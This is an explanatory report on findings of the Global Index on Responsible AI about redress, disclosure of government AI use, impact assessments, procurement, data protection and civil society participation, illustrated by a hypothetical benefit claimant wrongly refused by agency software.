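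Between 19% and 23% of companies in the UK and the rest of Europe disclose a policy to protect workers, compared with 7% to 9% in Latin America, Africa and Asia. The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO suggest that stronger regulation may be part of the reason. But European companies may also just publish more about their workforces, in which case their employees are not necessarily better protected.

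## Can people get redress, protect their data and take part in decisions about AI?

Suppose a mother applies for housing benefit. The agency's software compares her application with tax records, attributes a stranger's salary to her and refuses the claim. The agency tells her only that her income is too high. To get the money, she has to find out that software made the decision, see the data it used and reach an official who can overturn it. If the software keeps confusing people with similar names, somebody also has to get the agency to change it. The index covers these needs under separate topics, but she needs most of them at once, because she can't use a right to challenge automated decisions if she assumes that a clerk read her file.

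By the second edition, 43% of countries had a framework on redress for harm from AI. Only 27% had working arrangements for civil society groups to take part in AI policy, and 18% required disclosure of the AI systems government uses.

### Finding out that software made the decision

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI says that people should be "fully informed" when an algorithm makes or informs a decision, and that they should be able to ask a public institution for an explanation. It also warns that a lack of transparency can stop people from challenging decisions effectively, and so infringe their rights to a fair trial and a remedy. The *AI in Public Sector Transparency Tool* (2026) from Derechos Digitales, a digital rights organisation and the index's partner in Latin America, quotes both passages. The Recommendation is not binding, so people cannot take a public agency to court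 for ignoring it.

Disclosure of government AI systems is the weakest indicator in the second edition, and only 18% of countries (about 24) require it. The strongest is transparency and explainability in general, on which 58% of countries (about 78) have a framework. The Global Center on AI Governance concludes that governments regulate the transparency of AI but do not disclose their own use of it. The claimant could therefore live in a country that expects a bank to explain a refused loan but doesn't require the benefits office to disclose anything about its software.

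The two percentages may not be fully comparable. For transparency, the Center counts countries with "some form of framework", which includes guidelines, but for disclosure it refers to countries "requiring" it. If only binding rules count as a requirement, part of the gap comes from the stricter test for disclosure. Even so, 24 of 135 countries is very few.

Some governments publish registers, which are public lists of the algorithms they use. *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* (2024), a study for the intergovernmental Global Partnership on AI, covers 83 registers worldwide. A register helps journalists and researchers, but it would probably not help the claimant much, because she would have to suspect that software was involved before she looked. *Government automated decision making*, an article on the OECD's AI website, makes a similar point about Colombia, where published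 data about government systems does not by itself show citizens when a system has made or supported a decision. Disclosing the use of software in the refusal letter would help the claimant more than listing it in a register.

### Getting the decision corrected

In the first edition, 35 of 138 countries had a framework that provided for redress and remedy. Adams and colleagues found that most countries had no clear procedure for investigating complaints about AI, correcting errors or awarding compensation.

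The Global Index on Responsible AI also found that countries with total scores above 75 did well on remedy and that countries below that level did significantly worse. This is partly because remedy is one of the 19 areas that make up the total. But 92% of countries scored 50 or less, and only 11 or 12 scored higher. So at least 23 of the 35 frameworks on remedy belonged to countries with a total of 50 or less, where performance on remedy was much weaker. Many countries evidently had a framework on remedy but had done little else about it.

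Remedy had slightly more frameworks than labour protection (35 against 33), but it is 16th in the chart of thematic area scores, while labour protection is 13th. If the chart ranks the areas by score, governments, universities and civil society groups probably did less about remedy than about labour protection, apart from the frameworks.

The second edition still measures remedy separately. GIRAI's *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), a slide presentation of the method and findings, places remedy in the trust and safety dimension and gives the percentage of countries with a framework on each topic in that dimension. The 2026 country counts in this table are calculated from those percentages.

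| Topic | First edition (138 countries) | Second edition (135 countries) |
|---|---|---|
| Remedy and redress | 35 (25%) | 58 (43%) |
| AI impact assessments | 43 (31%) | 66 (49%) |
| Safety | 34 (25%) | 69 (51%) |
| Public procurement | 24 (17%) | no figure announced |
| Disclosure of government systems | not a separate area | 24 (18%) |

Frameworks on remedy have increased by about two thirds, and coverage of remedy is now close to the 42% average for all topics. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, may explain some of the increase because it provides for complaints and for explanations of certain decisions. However, the slides do not show whether the index counts the Act separately for each member state.

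The Center argues that governments treat AI safety as a technical problem and neglect harm to people. The table partly supports this. Safety and remedy started with almost the same number of countries, and safety then gained 35 while remedy gained 23. But a gain of 23 countries is too large to call neglect, and the safety topic also changed from "safety, accuracy and reliability" to "safety and security".

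It is much less clear how many of the 58 countries could help the claimant. Neither the announcement nor the slides give an implementation rate for remedy. If the average rate for all topics (55%) applied, about 32 countries would be carrying out their frameworks. In addition, 164 of 215 recent AI frameworks (76%) are non-binding. A country could therefore count among the 58 because its strategy promises a remedy to people harmed by AI, even if no official would have to reopen the claimant's case.

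A bill in the Philippines, which Adams and colleagues praised in 2024, was more specific. House Bill 7913 would let people choose a human alternative to an AI system where suitable, and would guarantee prompt human intervention and a remedy when a system malfunctions or makes an error. Human help would have to be available, fair, effective and reasonably accessible. These requirements matter in the benefit case because help that comes after eight months is too late for someone who owes rent, and an official who can see the software's answer but not the salary record behind it will probably confirm the mistake. The claimant would also need the payments she missed, and the agency should look for other people the software has mixed up in the same way.

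People who are refused a benefit may already have some means of redress under general law. Many countries let them appeal whether a clerk or a program made the decision, though the index does not count such laws. Courts can also act without an AI statute. In India, an activist petitioned the Telangana High Court in 2021 over the unregulated use of facial recognition, with support from the Internet Freedom Foundation, a civil society organisation, and the court took up the case. Most people who lose a benefit do not have that kind of support.

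Remedies of either kind depend on courts and agencies that work. After the first edition, the Center published a brief on how the rule of law relates to AI governance, enforcement and access to redress. The second edition includes rule of law and consumer protection among the enabling conditions, or background measures, for the trust and safety dimension. Including them is sensible, but it makes the dimension's score a poor guide to redress alone, because good courts could raise the score of a country with no procedure for complaints about AI.

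### Checks before a system goes into use

Ideally, the agency would have found the fault before the software refused anyone. In an impact assessment, an organisation works out whom a system could harm, and how, before using it. The agency might have run the software on last year's claims and noticed that it confuses people who share a name and a date of birth.

Coverage of impact assessments has grown from 43 countries to 66, but a framework can mention them without requiring them. Brazil's AI strategy, which the first edition gives as a good example, stresses the importance of assessing effects on safety, human rights and the environment. In 2024, Brazil was still discussing a bill with a dedicated section on assessments.

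Procurement rules matter because governments often buy their software. If the contract gives the agency no right to inspect the system, its own staff may be unable to tell the claimant why her claim was refused. In its standard bidding documents, Chile asks suppliers to check for bias and propose extra data protection measures, and its national AI policy includes plans to train procurement officials. Senegal and Rwanda had included better AI procurement in their plans by the time of the Index's first edition.

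Only 24 countries had a procurement framework then. The Center has announced no new count, although procurement is still an indicator. Procurement, disclosure and public-sector skills make up the dimension on government use of AI, which is the weakest of the five. Governments can set rules for their own purchases without facing a lobby of regulated companies, so the low figures are harder to excuse here than in labour law, for example.

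### Misuse by governments

The second edition also reports credible evidence that governments misused AI in 35 of the 135 countries (26%). The Center's announcement describes this only as "misuse and unacceptable uses of AI, like surveillance". The slides list a penalty for "Unacceptable Risk AI Use", which is probably the same measure. The EU's AI Act uses "unacceptable risk" for practices it bans, such as certain kinds of social scoring, but the slides don't show whether the index uses the EU's list.

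On that reading, the claimant's case would probably not count, because an agency that accidentally refuses eligible people has a bad system rather than an unacceptable one. An unacceptable system would be one that, for example, scores citizens on their political loyalty and cuts their benefits accordingly. The figure of 35 countries therefore does not measure how common wrongful automated decisions are.

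The other 100 countries are not necessarily free of misuse, since surveillance is easier to expose where journalists and courts are free to investigate it. A penalty based on such evidence could fall more heavily on a fairly open country than on a secretive one that does worse. But the penalty does not seem to be very large. The Center documents unacceptable-risk AI in Kenya, Ghana and Uganda, yet Kenya and Ghana still rank third and fourth in Africa and score above the global average.

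### Data protection

Data protection looks much stronger than remedy in the first edition. It is second in the chart of 19 thematic areas, behind international cooperation, which Adams and colleagues describe as the highest-scoring area.

Most countries have a general data protection law, and many passed theirs before they had any policy on AI. Such a law often comes with a regulator and a complaints procedure, so a government can extend it to AI more easily than it can create a new system of redress. But Adams and colleagues recommended that governments prioritise "the adoption or update" of data protection and privacy laws, which implies that some had no law or an outdated one.

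A good data protection law could let the claimant ask the agency for the data it holds on her, find the stranger's salary and have it removed. But correcting the record would not automatically reverse the refusal, and she might have to apply again or appeal separately. A law that covers only the collection, storage and security of data would also give her no right to an explanation.

Nigeria's Data Protection Act of 2023 prohibits decisions about people based solely on automated processing, according to *Global AI Governance Report Highlights Nigeria's Progress* (2026), an article on the index's second edition by the Nigerian campaign group Media Rights Agenda. The act counts as one of the country's major strengths in the index. A 2025 directive adds safeguards for the data of children and other vulnerable people.

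The word "solely" can weaken this kind of protection. If a clerk glances at the software's recommendation and clicks "refuse", the agency can argue that a human made the decision. There are often exceptions too. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, allows fully automated decisions where national law authorises them with suitable safeguards, and a parliament might well pass such a law for a benefits agency. Enforcement is another problem, because a regulator with few staff may be reluctant to challenge a large ministry, or may lack the power to fine one.

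The second edition gives no new count of countries for data protection, which it now treats as an enabling condition. The slides report 3,105 observations, or 23 for each of the 135 countries. The 17 policy indicators, five measures of civil society engagement and the penalty for unacceptable uses add up to 23, which leaves none for data protection. So the local researchers apparently did not investigate it separately, and its score presumably comes from existing data.

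This is defensible, since it is hard to distinguish countries on a topic where most of them have a law. But it leaves out the useful question of whether those laws protect people from automated decisions. The indicator on human oversight may cover some of this, but the Center has not announced a figure for it.

### Taking part in decisions about the rules

An appeal might get the claimant her money, but it will not necessarily change the software. To change it, people who know what happens to claimants need some influence over the agency or the law. A welfare rights group that had seen fifty similar refusals could tell a ministry far more than any single applicant could.

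In the first edition, Adams and colleagues listed participation among the areas that needed attention, although it ranked seventh of 19 in their chart. Most countries scored so low overall that an area could rank above the middle and still be weak. The area was also called "public participation and awareness", so a campaign to inform people about AI may have counted alongside a consultation that let them object to a policy. As an example of consultation, Morocco's National Council for Human Rights held national meetings on human rights in digital and AI systems and published a summary of the results.

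The second edition uses a narrower measure and finds that 36 countries (27%) have working mechanisms for civil society organisations to take part in AI governance. Focusing on organisations rather than individuals is reasonable, since few people have time to follow AI policy, but their participation helps the claimant only if one of them represents people like her. An advisory council of universities and technology associations might satisfy the indicator without including anyone who has claimed a benefit.

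Consultation is also rare when governments carry out their policies. Consultations involving several kinds of stakeholder appear only 31 times in the second edition's implementation record. The Center gives no total for comparison, but its other figures allow a rough estimate:

- 17 policy indicators in 135 countries make 2,295 possible cases.
- Frameworks cover about 42% of them, or roughly 960.
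- There is evidence of implementation in 55% of those, or roughly 530.

About 6% of the implemented cases involved a consultation, assuming each consultation belongs to a different case. The true share may be higher because ministries do not always publish whom they consulted, but it would have to be several times higher for consultation to look normal.

Even a well-run consultation may miss many of the people AI affects. The Center helped survey 3,095 South Africans and found that around two thirds had a very limited understanding of what "AI" means. An invitation to comment on a national AI strategy would probably mean little to them. Many could still describe being refused a grant when nobody could explain why, so a ministry would probably learn more by asking about that.
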